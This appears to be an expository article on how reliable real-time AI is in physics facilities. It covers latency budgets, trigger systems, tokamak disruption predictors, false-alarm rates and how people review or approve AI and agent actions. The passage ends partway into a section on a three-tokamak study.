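# Reliability of AI that interprets data during physics experiments

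## How AI is used while a physics experiment is running

Large physics facilities use artificial intelligence to interpret measurements while an experiment is still running. These programs select which particle collisions to record, warn operators that part of an accelerator has failed, turn X-ray scattering patterns into images, and choose the next spot on a sample to scan. A physicist who doubts the result of an analysis done after the experiment can run it again. During the experiment, however, a person or machine acts on the program's output immediately, and some of these actions, such as not recording a collision, can't be undone.

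A *real-time output* is a model's interpretation or recommendation that must arrive early enough to act on while the experiment is running. Its *deadline* is the last moment it is useful. *Latency* is the time from a measurement to the resulting action, or to a named step in between.

Facilities accept the risk mainly because people can't keep up with the data. The control system of the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California, tracks about 200,000 quantities, and its successor will record 2 million (Humble, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022, *Beam-based RF Station Fault Identification at the SLAC Linac Coherent Light Source*). Detectors at X-ray sources can produce up to about 100,000 images a second (Itow, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Future of Artificial Intelligence for Science in Japan 2024 Community Report*).

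Time on the machine is scarce too. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, puts a visiting team's allotment at 48 to 96 hours. A scripted scan measures a grid point by point and continues even if the sample has degraded. Some battery materials fail at rare notches on the surface of their particles. Le Houx estimates that a grid scan of these materials wastes more than 90% of the beam time on areas where nothing is happening, and elsewhere in the paper puts the waste at more than 99% of the X-rays. These figures are rough, but they show why a team with three days would want software that finds the notches.

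Some events are over before a person could notice them. At SuperKEKB, an electron-positron collider in Japan, a large part of the beam sometimes vanishes within tens of microseconds. The abort system needs 20 to 30 microseconds to dump the beam after a sensor triggers, so damage can occur before the dump is complete. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (Haigh, Horak and colleagues, 2026) reports that such losses have damaged collimators, the movable blocks that stop stray particles, and about 2% of the gates of the innermost detector, which has been switched off during data-taking ever since. The team trained a neural network to forecast the beam's sideways oscillations, which often grow before the beam is lost. In 86–90% of 173 recorded events, the network triggered before a stand-in for the existing sensors, with an average lead of 25 to 30 microseconds,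 about as long as the abort takes. It has so far run only on recordings, and its false-alarm rate on a live beam is unknown.

### From measurement to action

MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) describes a trial at Argonne National Laboratory in which researchers asked an AI agent, in plain language, to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip.

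The loop begins when X-rays strike a small patch of the chip and scatter into a pattern, which the detector records. Software then cuts the raw readings down to what the next step needs, a process called data reduction. The Argonne team used ptychography, a technique that combines the patterns from many overlapping patches into one sharp image. A model interprets the image, for example by locating a boundary, and this interpretation leads to a recommendation to scan a particular area next. Motors carry out the recommendation, and the detector takes its next measurement in that area.

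Le Houx stresses that the raw patterns cannot be understood until software converts them into physical space. A scientist who glances at the detector screen will therefore probably not notice if the reconstructed image is wrong.

The three outputs near the end of the loop are easy to confuse. An *interpretation* is a claim about what the data show. A *recommendation* is a claim about what to do. An *action* changes something, for example by moving a motor, raising a magnet current or deleting the data from a collision. Le Houx's scale of autonomy also has separate columns for who interprets the data and who moves the equipment. A robot that follows a fixed script has no autonomy, even if it changes samples a hundred times a second.

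Errors in an interpretation carry over into the recommendations and actions based on it. Suppose the model places the chip boundary slightly to the left of where it really is. Scanning there is a sensible recommendation given that estimate, and the motors carry it out exactly. The result is a sharp image of the wrong place, and the next interpretation starts from that image. A correct interpretation can also lead to a bad choice of what to do.

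A person who reviews a model's recommendation before it takes effect can stop an error, but only if they have information besides the model's output. Some systems allow no such review. A collision selection system, for example, discards a collision almost as soon as it classifies it as uninteresting.

### Five settings

**Collider triggers.** A collider produces far more data than anyone can store, so each experiment has a *trigger*, a system that decides within microseconds to seconds which collisions to record. In its last run, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN produced up to 30 million collisions and about a petabyte of data per second. At ATLAS and CMS, its two general-purpose experiments, a first stage built from dedicated electronics rejected about 99.75% of collisions using coarse information from parts of the detector (SMARTHEP Network, 2025, *Review of Machine Learning for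 Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider*). The rest went on to a second stage, where software could use data from the full detector. CMS also ran neural networks in the first stage to select unusual collisions. CERN shut the LHC down in mid-2026 and plans to switch on an upgraded machine in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*).

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its characteristic failure is the *disruption*, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine, and researchers train models to recognise when one is coming. Even a slowly growing problem leaves less time to respond than it appears to. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* (2026) describes a conventional controller, with no AI, for a simulated plasma that tends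 to drift up or down. The drift takes about 238 milliseconds to build up and the controller acts every millisecond, but measurements that arrived 3 milliseconds late made its performance marginal, because every command relied on information three cycles old and small errors accumulated over hundreds of cycles. The controller could handle either a 1-millisecond delay or a lower limit on its voltage, but failed when it had both.

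**X-ray and neutron beamlines.** A *beamline* is an experimental station that receives X-rays or neutrons from a large source. Here AI is mostly used to choose where to measure next. In a demonstration at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state, software analysed images as they came in, identified interesting regions of a complex sample and scanned them at high resolution without human intervention. A staff scientist quoted in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) says that such an experiment can run for hours. In a test at Cornell's synchrotron, a remote AI system read X-ray data from a metal sample and directed the next measurements, according to *Cornell team shares national award for AI-guided X-ray experiments* (2026).

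**Accelerators.** Colliders and large X-ray sources depend on a particle accelerator, and when it stops, so does every experiment attached to it. AI helps tune the beam and find faults. In 2019, Jefferson Laboratory in Virginia lost an average of 58 minutes of beam time a day to automatic shutdowns ("trips") in the radio-frequency (RF) system that drives the particles forward. *Superconducting radio-frequency cavity fault classification using machine learning at Jefferson Laboratory* (2020) describes a prototype that identifies for operators which accelerating cavity failed first and the type of fault. Experts could already work this out from the stored signals, but not in real time.

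Gravitational-wave observatories compare laser beams in two perpendicular arms, each several kilometres long, to measure the tiny stretching of space that follows a collision of black holes or neutron stars. Itow and colleagues note that candidate signals are rare and often buried in background. When software finds a promising one, the observatory alerts astronomers so that they can point their telescopes before any light from the collision fades. A false alert therefore wastes observing time at institutions that had no part in the analysis.

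### The kinds of model

When a result is needed within microseconds, engineers run small neural networks on an *FPGA*, a reprogrammable chip that performs a fixed calculation with a fixed, very short delay. To make a network fit, they remove connections, store its numbers at lower precision or train a small network to imitate a larger one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a network that Fermilab researchers trained to regulate the magnet current of an accelerator called the Booster. In simulation, its error was roughly half that of the existing controller, and on an FPGA it produced each output in a few microseconds. The team tested the chip on a bench and did not connect it to the running accelerator.

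Larger networks run on ordinary processors or graphics cards near the experiment. They take longer and can use far more of the data. The second stage of the LHC triggers worked this way, as does much image reconstruction. The SMARTHEP Network describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and warns that a model that must run in real time may not match the version physicists use for later analysis.

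An optimiser proposes settings, usually by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and their results, then suggests a new setting that looks either promising or informative. *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026) applies this method to the small magnets that steer a beam. A physics model handles the focusing, and the optimiser corrects only for what the physics model can't predict, such as slightly misaligned parts. The control system limits every command, so a poor suggestion can waste time but can't bypass the safety system.

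The newest kind is the *language-model agent*, a large language model that plans steps and calls software tools, including tools that move equipment. The Advanced Light Source in California has one that turns plain-language requests into control scripts. For LCLS-II, *Autonomous operation of the DIAG0 diagnostic line for 6D phase-space monitoring* (2026) suggests that agents could eventually make decisions such as when to pause data-taking. An agent usually relies on another program to interpret the data, so that program's mistakes can add to the agent's own.

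### A worked example: the SLAC fault finder

In 2023 the US Department of Energy publicised a system that identifies faulty accelerator components for operators at LCLS. Its interpretation of the data is simple, and a human acts on it.

LCLS accelerates electrons with 82 RF stations. If one loses power, the electrons arrive with the wrong energy and the X-rays change. Each station has a status signal that is supposed to report this, but it updates only about every five seconds, while the beam pulses 120 times a second. The signal is also unreliable. Over five and a half weeks in late 2020, it produced 1,237 warnings, and Humble and colleagues found that only 385 coincided with a visible drop in the machine's performance.

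To solve this, they accepted a station's warning only if the beam moved at the same time. Four monitors are placed where a change in energy shifts the beam sideways. For each monitor, the algorithm computes (x − m) / s, where x is the latest reading, m is the median of the previous five seconds and s is a measure of the usual scatter. It then takes the geometric mean of the scores across the monitors and over ten consecutive pulses. This penalises disagreement, so one noisy monitor is unlikely to trigger an alarm by itself. If the result passes a threshold during the warning, the algorithm confirms the fault. The DOE Office of Science's *AI Doctor Keeps a Mile-Long Particle Accelerator Healthy* calls this AI, although the method is plain statistics and involves no training.

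The cross-check left 405 warnings, of which 37 were *false alarms*, or warnings without a real fault. It wrongly dismissed 17 of the 385 real faults. These are *misses*, a term that also covers warnings that come too late to use. The figure of 17 is an undercount because it includes only faults that the old status signal had flagged. When Humble and colleagues started from a more sensitive signal, they found at least 168 more faults.

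The study did not track what operators did after individual errors, so the consequences have to be inferred from how SLAC runs the machine. If the system identifies a healthy station as faulty, the operator switches it off and brings in one of the few spares. Most of these faults last less than about ten seconds, so the beam has probably recovered by then, and the swap seems to have worked. The faulty station stays in service, and there is one fewer spare, which can narrow the range of X-ray energies available to users. The log now lists the wrong station, technicians may spend a day testing working equipment, and anyone who later trains a model on that log trains it on the same mistake. The spread of a wrong output into decisions, recorded data, later analysis or later models is called *propagation*.

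If the AI misses a severe fault, the machine's protection system stops the beam and the operators search through hundreds of data streams for the cause, as they did before. Missing a mild fault is arguably worse for the science, because the fault is over before anyone looks and the visiting team's data contain an unmarked stretch of X-rays at slightly the wrong energy. Operators also lose early warning when faults are missed. In April and November 2021, one station had bursts of faults that the old status signal missed entirely, and several maintenance reports about that station followed.

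The Department of Energy wrote in 2023 that the control room was using the method. SLAC has since developed a successor that uses neural networks and a more informative signal, the timing of each station's radio wave relative to the beam. Liang, Colocho and colleagues tested it on about 230 hours of operation from January 2024 (*Coincident learning for beam-based rf station fault identification using phase information*, 2025). It produced 548 alarms, and experts confirmed 482 of them. The other 66 amount to about one false alarm every three and a half hours.

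The cases where it raises no alarm are more troubling. One group of stations produced no alarms from the new signal because a software fault had stopped their data from being recorded. On an alarm list, a station without data looks the same as a healthy one. Another station produced more than 10,000 spikes in one day. Each was too small to pass the first filter, so the networks never examined them as possible faults, though together such spikes can degrade the beam. In December 2025, SLAC was still installing the new version, which sends its alerts to an operator's screen.

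## How much time there is for an answer and a check

An output is *timely* if it arrives before its deadline. A correct answer that arrives late counts as a miss, as do the faults that SLAC's software never flagged.

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system for a Chinese tokamak. The team counted a warning as a success only if it came at least 15 milliseconds before the disruption, which leaves time for a valve to flood the plasma with gas and reduce the damage. A later warning would count as a miss, even if it was correct. The system caught 42 of 51 disruptions and raised false alarms in 18 of 109 normal plasma runs.

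### Average speed and throughput

A model can be fast on average and still miss its deadlines. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, timed the neural networks used at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. One network, which reconstructs the state of the plasma, had to answer every millisecond. It took about a third of a millisecond on an idle processor core. When the team ran four other busy programs on the same core, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and its median response took 5.3 seconds. The same network missed none once the operating system gave it priority over the other programs.

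Engineers therefore look at the slowest responses. A common measure is the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of answers arrive. It can mislead because it leaves out the slowest 1%, which is ten answers every second in a controller that runs a thousand times a second. Another DIII-D network, which predicts a plasma instability, had a 99th percentile of 16 microseconds on a processor core and 97 on a graphics card, but its slowest responses took 120 and 133 microseconds respectively. Either device is fast enough for a deadline of one millisecond, but both would sometimes miss a deadline of 100 microseconds.

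The software also responds more slowly just after it starts. Zhou and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses, and only three took slightly more than a millisecond, but the sample left out the first 200 milliseconds after start-up. They recommend warming up the model by running it before the plasma starts.

*Throughput* is the number of results a system produces per second, and it can be high even when each result takes a long time. Bunches of protons cross in the LHC every 25 nanoseconds, and the first stage of the ATLAS trigger has 2.5 microseconds for each decision, so about 100 decisions are in progress at once. The second stage also works on many collisions at once, using ordinary computers. *Performance of the ATLAS Trigger System in 2015* (2016) reports that 80,000 collisions arrived per second and each took an average of 235 milliseconds to process. Multiplying the two gives 18,800 busy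 processor cores, or 67% of the 28,000 available. More cores would let ATLAS process more collisions per second, but each would still take 235 milliseconds on average.

Graphics cards are similarly limited because they achieve high throughput by processing many inputs together, and a plasma controller has only one new input per cycle. For the smallest network that Chen and colleagues tested, the 99th-percentile latency was 3.6 microseconds on one processor core and 28 microseconds on the graphics card.

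### Hard and soft deadlines

A deadline is *hard* if a late output is worthless, and *soft* if the output only loses value as time passes. The first stage at ATLAS has a hard deadline. According to *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023), all processing must finish within the 2.5 microseconds that the detector's electronics allow. The second stage is less strict. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) gives a typical decision time of 300 milliseconds, during which a buffer holds the data. If the online system fails while processing a collision, ATLAS can send the data to a separate "debug stream" and process them again later.

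Gravitational wave alerts mostly have soft deadlines, since a telescope that turns a minute late can often still see something. Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues tested the alert system by adding simulated signals to a week of recorded data (*Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy*, 2026). Half of the alerts went out within 26 seconds of the simulated merger and 90% within 78 seconds. In real operation the median was 30 seconds, which includes data preparation that the test left out.

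The same system also sends early warnings, which should arrive before two stars merge so that telescopes can observe the merger. The test produced 23 significant early warnings. The earliest went out 31 seconds before the merger, but the median went out 7 seconds after it, so more than half served only as quick ordinary alerts.

Designers have some control over deadlines. The first trigger stage at CMS has had 3.8 microseconds, and *Using AI on FPGAs for the CMS Overlap Muon Track Finder for the HL-LHC* (2025) gives the figure for the upgraded detector as 12.5 microseconds. LHCb, another LHC experiment, put a 30-petabyte disk buffer between its two trigger stages (*Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (2024)). This lets it calibrate the detector, usually in a few minutes, before the second stage selects events. A buffer is probably the simplest way to make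 time for a check, if the experiment can afford the storage.

### A latency budget

How fast must a system be to steer an experiment? Le Houx proposes a rule for beamlines:

readout + transport + reduction + inference + actuation ≤ t / κ

Readout is the time the detector takes before it can send an image. Transport is the size of the image divided by the speed of the network. Reduction is the time taken to convert the raw data into physical quantities, inference is the time the model takes to run, and actuation is the time the motors take to move and settle. On the right, t is the timescale of the process under study, which is the smallest distance the experiment must resolve divided by the speed at which the process moves. The safety factor κ is 10 or more.

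Le Houx gives the example of a crack that grows at 1 micrometre per second, in an experiment that must resolve 100 nanometres. The crack covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, so a safety factor of 10 leaves 10 milliseconds for the whole loop. Sending a 100-megabyte image over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 80 milliseconds, eight times that limit, before any model has run.

The factor of 10 is one author's proposal, and Le Houx did not test it on a beamline. Le Houx uses the factor to avoid sampling a process too rarely to follow it, and links the rule to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. That theorem requires only slightly more than two samples per cycle, so 10 is an engineering margin. In the crack example, the transfer is too slow even with a factor of 2, which gives a budget of 50 milliseconds. It fits only if the factor is 1.25 or less. On a link ten times faster, the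 transfer takes 8 milliseconds, which leaves 42 milliseconds for everything else with a factor of 2 but only 2 milliseconds with a factor of 10.

Judging by DIII-D's controllers, engineers choose the margin to suit the task. Chen and colleagues list one controller that updates at least every 10 milliseconds to use a warning of about 200 milliseconds, which is 20 times as long. Another updates every 20 milliseconds to control plasma profiles that change over more than 100 milliseconds, about 5 times as long.

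Le Houx's sum has no term for a check, so any check that must finish before the action uses part of the same time budget. It also omits the time needed to collect enough data to interpret. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026), a simulation of a planned DIII-D system, counts that time separately. The network needs 128 microseconds of measurements before it can start, and delivering the result takes a median of about 92 more, by which time the oldest measurement is about 220 microseconds old. These are design figures, not measured times.

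An action can also be slow to take effect. At EXL-50U, the computers need less than a millisecond and the gas valve opens in half a millisecond. In the one plasma run that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail, the plasma's temperature collapsed about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and its current began to fall after about 13 milliseconds. Most of the 15-millisecond warning therefore passes while the gas acts and the plasma responds, so a faster neural network would save very little time.

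### Proxy signals

If the full data take too long to process, a model can work from a *proxy signal*, a smaller or simpler measurement that stands in for them. Le Houx suggests using a few two-dimensional X-ray projections in place of a full three-dimensional reconstruction. Another suggested proxy is the kurtosis, a single number that measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. For an X-ray diffraction peak, it should be near zero in undamaged material and much higher around a strained notch. An FPGA could calculate it as the data arrive, so the decision would not have to wait for a 100-megabyte image to cross the network.

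Systems that must answer quickly work with incomplete information. LHCb's fast first stage reconstructs only particle tracks that pass through the sensor nearest the collision. *A Downstream and vertexing algorithm for Long Lived Particles (LLP) selection* (2025) explains that this hurts searches for long-lived particles, because some of their decay products first appear more than about a metre from the collision. At DIII-D, the control system reduces one fast signal to 1,000 samples a second for a model meant to detect waves that oscillate about 100,000 times a second. That rate is too low to capture the oscillation itself, so the model has to infer the wave from slower changes. EXL-50U's predictor uses only eight signals, partly because some useful magnetic measurements were not yet available in real time.

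A check based on the same proxy as the answer misses the same things. To find out what those are, physicists have to save some of the full data and compare the proxy with them after the deadline.

Faster hardware can sometimes avoid the compromise. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) reports a neural network that runs in 4.4 microseconds on an FPGA. In *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (2026), Gonski, Ott and colleagues expect future experiments to use FPGAs for decisions made in under a microsecond and graphics cards where they need more flexibility. Chen and colleagues object that fusion researchers change their models too often to justify building hardware for each one.

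### Which checks fit

Beamlines and language-model agents have far more time. In *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025), one beamline took about 10 seconds per measurement and another about 10 minutes. Because of this difference, the team let only the faster beamline's software add measurements to the queue. The slower beamline's software only reported suggestions.

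At the Advanced Light Source, a language-model agent prepared an experiment in a few minutes, and the measurements took about an hour (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, 2025). At Brookhaven's X-ray source, a scientist worked with a team of agents that wrote and changed the measurement software during the experiment. A requested change to the measurement strategy took effect after a median of 22 minutes, 12 of them after the scientist had authorised it (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, 2026).

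The table compares these budgets. Its last column gives checks that would fit in the time, whether or not the facility uses them.

| System | Time | Checks that fit before the action |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage collider triggers | 2.5 microseconds at ATLAS, 3.8 at CMS | Fixed rules on the chip, such as rejecting impossible input values |
| Predicting instabilities at the plasma edge, DIII-D | 2-millisecond cycle, with 0.2 for the model (Chen and colleagues) | Range checks; comparison with a second small network |
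| Disruption warning, EXL-50U | 15 milliseconds' warning, under 1 to compute (Zhou and colleagues) | Range checks; perhaps one more reading to confirm the alarm |
| Second-stage trigger, ATLAS | About 300 milliseconds (Toffolin) | Reconstruction from the full detector |
| X-ray beamlines | About 10 seconds to 10 minutes per measurement | Comparison with a physics model; a person's review at the slow end |
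| Gravitational-wave alerts | Median of 30 seconds (Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues) | Comparison between search programs |
| Language-model agents | Minutes to an hour (Hellert and colleagues; Luthra and colleagues) | Simulation; a person's approval of the plan |

The model may use only a small part of the available time. One CMS network for detecting unusual collisions runs in under 200 nanoseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025). The rest of the time goes to moving data and the other steps of the trigger.

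### Can people review decisions this fast?

At a collider, people can't check an AI system's outputs one by one as they arrive. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and in that time the LHC's proton bunches cross 8 million times. But people can decide beforehand which outputs the system may act on, what limits apply to its actions, and what happens if an output is late.

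*PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* (2026) describes a program that searches for gravitational waves. A candidate triggers an automatic notice if noise would produce such a signal less than twice a day. Candidates that pass a stricter threshold count as significant, and people review them before the collaboration sends a written circular. In Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues' test, the system called in a reviewer after a median of 13 seconds and sent the first notice after 26. Nobody can assess a candidate properly in the time between, so the thresholds determine whether the system sends the first notice.

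A person can also approve a whole series of actions in advance. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves an agent's laboratory plan once, including which samples it may use and how many injections it may make. Software then checks every request against those limits. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), an agent that runs an instrument for analysing materials drafts the safety limits, a person approves them and the control software enforces them. These limits are only as good as the approval, because someone who signs without working through the numbers has accepted the agent's own judgement of what is safe.

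A *fallback* is a simpler, trusted procedure that takes over when an output is late or rejected, and it has to meet the deadline too. Le Houx would return control to a person whenever the loop is too slow. With the growing crack, a person would be even slower than the loop, so in practice steering would stop and only recording would continue.

Reviewing each output by hand can take a lot of time. IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, searches for neutrinos that arrive together with gravitational waves. *Results from IceCube Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2025) reports that replacing manual vetting with automatic notices cut the median response time from 56 minutes to 22. People still write the circulars about the strongest candidates. For the Swift space telescope, even a short delay can be too long. *The Constant Evolution of the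 Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory* (2026) describes a case in which an order to turn reached the spacecraft 7 seconds before a predicted merger, over a radio link that takes about 10 seconds. If someone had spent 10 seconds approving the order, it would have arrived after the merger.

There is time to check an action when an agent takes minutes to prepare it. The Advanced Light Source requires an operator's approval before its agent changes a machine setting, which adds little time to an hour of measurements. At Brookhaven, a scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points were 0.05 millimetres apart, although the minimum step was supposed to be 0.01 millimetres. One agent had already confirmed that the setting was correct, but the software was ignoring it. Another agent fixed the code.

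## What errors cost and how rare they must be

The wrong step size at Brookhaven wasted some beam time at most. A disruption predictor's mistake can result in a melted wall, so the predictor has to make mistakes far less often. *Required reliability* is the highest rate of misses and the highest rate of false alarms that a facility can tolerate, given the consequences of each.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is a poor guide to whether errors are rare enough. If 1% of a tokamak's discharges (single runs of plasma, usually lasting seconds) end in a disruption, a program that never gives a warning will be 99% accurate but miss every disruption. A facility therefore needs separate limits on misses and false alarms.

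Both limits depend largely on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Wasted computing does the least harm because a computer can rerun the job. Lost beam time is harder to replace, and lost data can be impossible to replace if it came from a one-time event such as a black hole merger. Damaged equipment usually does the most harm because the facility also loses the measurements it would have made with that equipment, as happened with SuperKEKB's innermost detector.

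The same mistake can do more harm on a larger machine. On present tokamaks, disruptions mostly waste operating time, according to *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), and physicists often accept them as a by-product of exploring the machine's limits. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, will hold so much energy that a disruption could damage the machine. For commercial power plants, *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites an economic analysis in which even moderate disruption rates raised the price of electricity enough to threaten the business.

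### Why most warnings of a rare event can be false

Suppose a tokamak runs 1,000 discharges and 10 of them disrupt. A predictor that detects 95% of disruptions and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal discharges would give, on average, 9.5 correct warnings (95% of 10) and 49.5 false ones (5% of 990). Only about 16% of its warnings would be correct.

The figure is low because disruptions are rare. If 145 of the 1,000 discharges disrupted, about the share in one large DIII-D dataset, 76% of the same predictor's warnings would be right. Better detection would barely help. With 10 disruptions, even if the predictor caught all of them, only 17% of its warnings would be right. To make half of the warnings right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% of normal discharges, and to make 90% right, to about 0.1%.

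The effect is also large for real predictors. A machine-learning predictor called APODIS ran live at the Joint European Torus (JET), a large tokamak in England. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) gives its success rate as 85.38% and its false-alarm rate as 2.46%. Disruptions ended roughly 3–4% of JET's routine discharges, so a little over half of the warnings would be right. If the same predictor ran on a machine where 1% of discharges disrupt, about a quarter of its warnings would be right.

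### Setting the threshold

A predictor usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the score is a *calibrated probability*, meaning it matches how often disruptions follow, the best threshold is determined by how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

Let p be the probability of a disruption, D the cost of a disruption that nobody mitigates, M the cost of a mitigated one, and S the cost of a needless shutdown. Waiting costs p × D on average. Shutting down costs p × M + (1 − p) × S. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when

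p > S / (S + D − M)

If mitigating a disruption prevents as much loss as a needless shutdown causes, the system should act only when a disruption is more likely than not. If mitigation prevents 99 times as much loss, the system should act once the probability reaches 1%, and nearly all alarms raised at that probability will be false.

In the illustrative tokamak, the predictor prevents the damage from 9.5 disruptions and causes 49.5 needless shutdowns. It is worth using only if mitigating a disruption prevents more harm than about five needless shutdowns cause. A small machine that recovers from a disruption in minutes might do better without a predictor.

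In *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues propose a preliminary design for ITER in which the control system first looks for an instability or equipment fault that will end the discharge. If it finds one, it checks whether the plasma has enough energy or current to do damage. If not, it lets the disruption happen. They expect heat damage to make mitigation necessary above about 25 megajoules of thermal energy or 5 million amperes of plasma current. Above about 8 million amperes, mitigation must also be highly reliable because of mechanical forces.

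### How much warning a tokamak needs

A typical disruption has two stages. In the thermal quench, the plasma loses its heat in about a millisecond. In the current quench, its current decays over tens of milliseconds or longer, which puts large forces on the machine. The collapsing current can also accelerate electrons to very high energies, and these *runaway electrons* can melt parts of the wall.

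Mitigation means injecting material that makes the plasma release its energy less destructively. This ends the discharge, so the predictor only has to give a yes or no, early enough for the material to arrive. ITER will inject frozen pellets, and *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025) shows them travelling at 1,800 kilometres per hour. Even at that speed, a pellet takes 10 milliseconds to cover 5 metres.

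Avoidance means preventing a disruption entirely, by restoring the plasma's stability or ending the discharge gently. Strait, Barr and colleagues (2019) point out in a review of disruption prevention for ITER that the control system must then identify what is going wrong early enough to change it. On J-TEXT, a tokamak in China, a neural network predicts disruptions that occur when the plasma becomes too dense, and the controller responds by closing the valve that feeds in gas. Zhou and colleagues give the average warning time as about 40 milliseconds. That is short for avoidance, but the system handles one known cause with a simple remedy. A slower remedy, such as a controlled reduction of the current, needs much more time.

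Many studies now use a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption. This deadline comes from DisruptionBench, a public benchmark with data from three tokamaks (Spangher, Bonotto and Arnold, 2025, *DisruptionBench and Complimentary New Models*). It is based on the minimum time ITER's mitigation system needs to act. Pautasso and colleagues put the delay between the trigger and its effect at 20 to 30 milliseconds in one passage and above 30 in another, and Strait and colleagues say that as little as 30 milliseconds of warning might be enough. The 40-millisecond deadline therefore seems to include a small margin.

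The warning time needed before a disruption varies by machine. JET needed at least 30 milliseconds. On DIII-D, 20 milliseconds is enough to inject gas, according to *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes* (2016). *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) also used 20 milliseconds, for the Chinese tokamak EAST, and reports a late-alarm rate of 12.35%. The model could detect the signs in those discharges, but they appeared less than 20 milliseconds before the disruption, so a faster gas valve would have helped, but a better model would not have helped much.

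Operators of ADITYA, a small Indian tokamak, want to know within the first 20 to 50 milliseconds of a discharge whether it will disrupt, in time to leave off a stage of the power supply that a disruption would strain. Agarwal and colleagues' best model reached an *AUC* of 0.87, which means that it had an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen disrupting discharge higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%.

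### What ITER requires

*Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) gives the targets for operation at high current and energy. About 1% of discharges are allowed to disrupt, and the mitigation system must mitigate about 95% of thermal quenches and 99% of current quenches. The target for current quenches is stricter, but if the predictor misses the thermal quench, sensors can still detect the disruption in progress and trigger mitigation of the current quench.

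Multiplying the rates gives about one unmitigated current quench in 10,000 discharges and one unmitigated thermal quench in 2,000. Strait and colleagues also put the tolerable rate of unmitigated disruptions near full current at about 1 in 10,000. They warn that above 8.4 million amperes, some could be so severe that the machine could withstand only one or two in its lifetime. The targets cover every step from sensor to pellet, so the predictor has to do better than 95% to allow for injector failures.

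There seems to be no comparable number for false alarms. Pautasso and colleagues call the trigger reliable if it acts on all the plasmas that need mitigation and on no others, and they ask for "few/no false alarms". *Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) describes the trigger as a "balanced decision" that prevention can no longer work. Without a numerical limit on false alarms, nobody can say whether a predictor is good enough, because almost any predictor can reach 95% detection if it is allowed enough false alarms.

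Predictors on existing machines typically caught 80–90% of disruptions when Pautasso and colleagues wrote. The ITER Organization has said that recent success rates give it confidence that a robust system will be ready. But in *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities to support the new baseline ITER*, its own staff (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) wrote that researchers must still develop reliable predictors that can move between tokamaks with little retraining. In *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) moved a predictor from EAST to J-TEXT without any J-TEXT discharges, and it gave correct early warnings 57% of the time. Computing speed is probably not the obstacle, since Arranz (2026) ran APODIS in ITER's real-time software and met the latency requirements.

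Engineers have time to improve disruption prediction, since ITER plans to start research operation in 2034 and to burn deuterium and tritium, its full-power fuel, from 2039. But the targets will be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of disruptions, engineers would need about 300 disruptions in a row without a miss. If 1% of discharges disrupt, that takes about 30,000 discharges. Most of the evidence will have to come from other tokamaks and from ITER's early, low-current operation, when disruptions do less harm.

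### A test on three tokamaks

In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (September 2026), Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared several ways to train a predictor, mainly to determine what a model should learn to predict. They used DisruptionBench's recordings from DIII-D, EAST and Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT.

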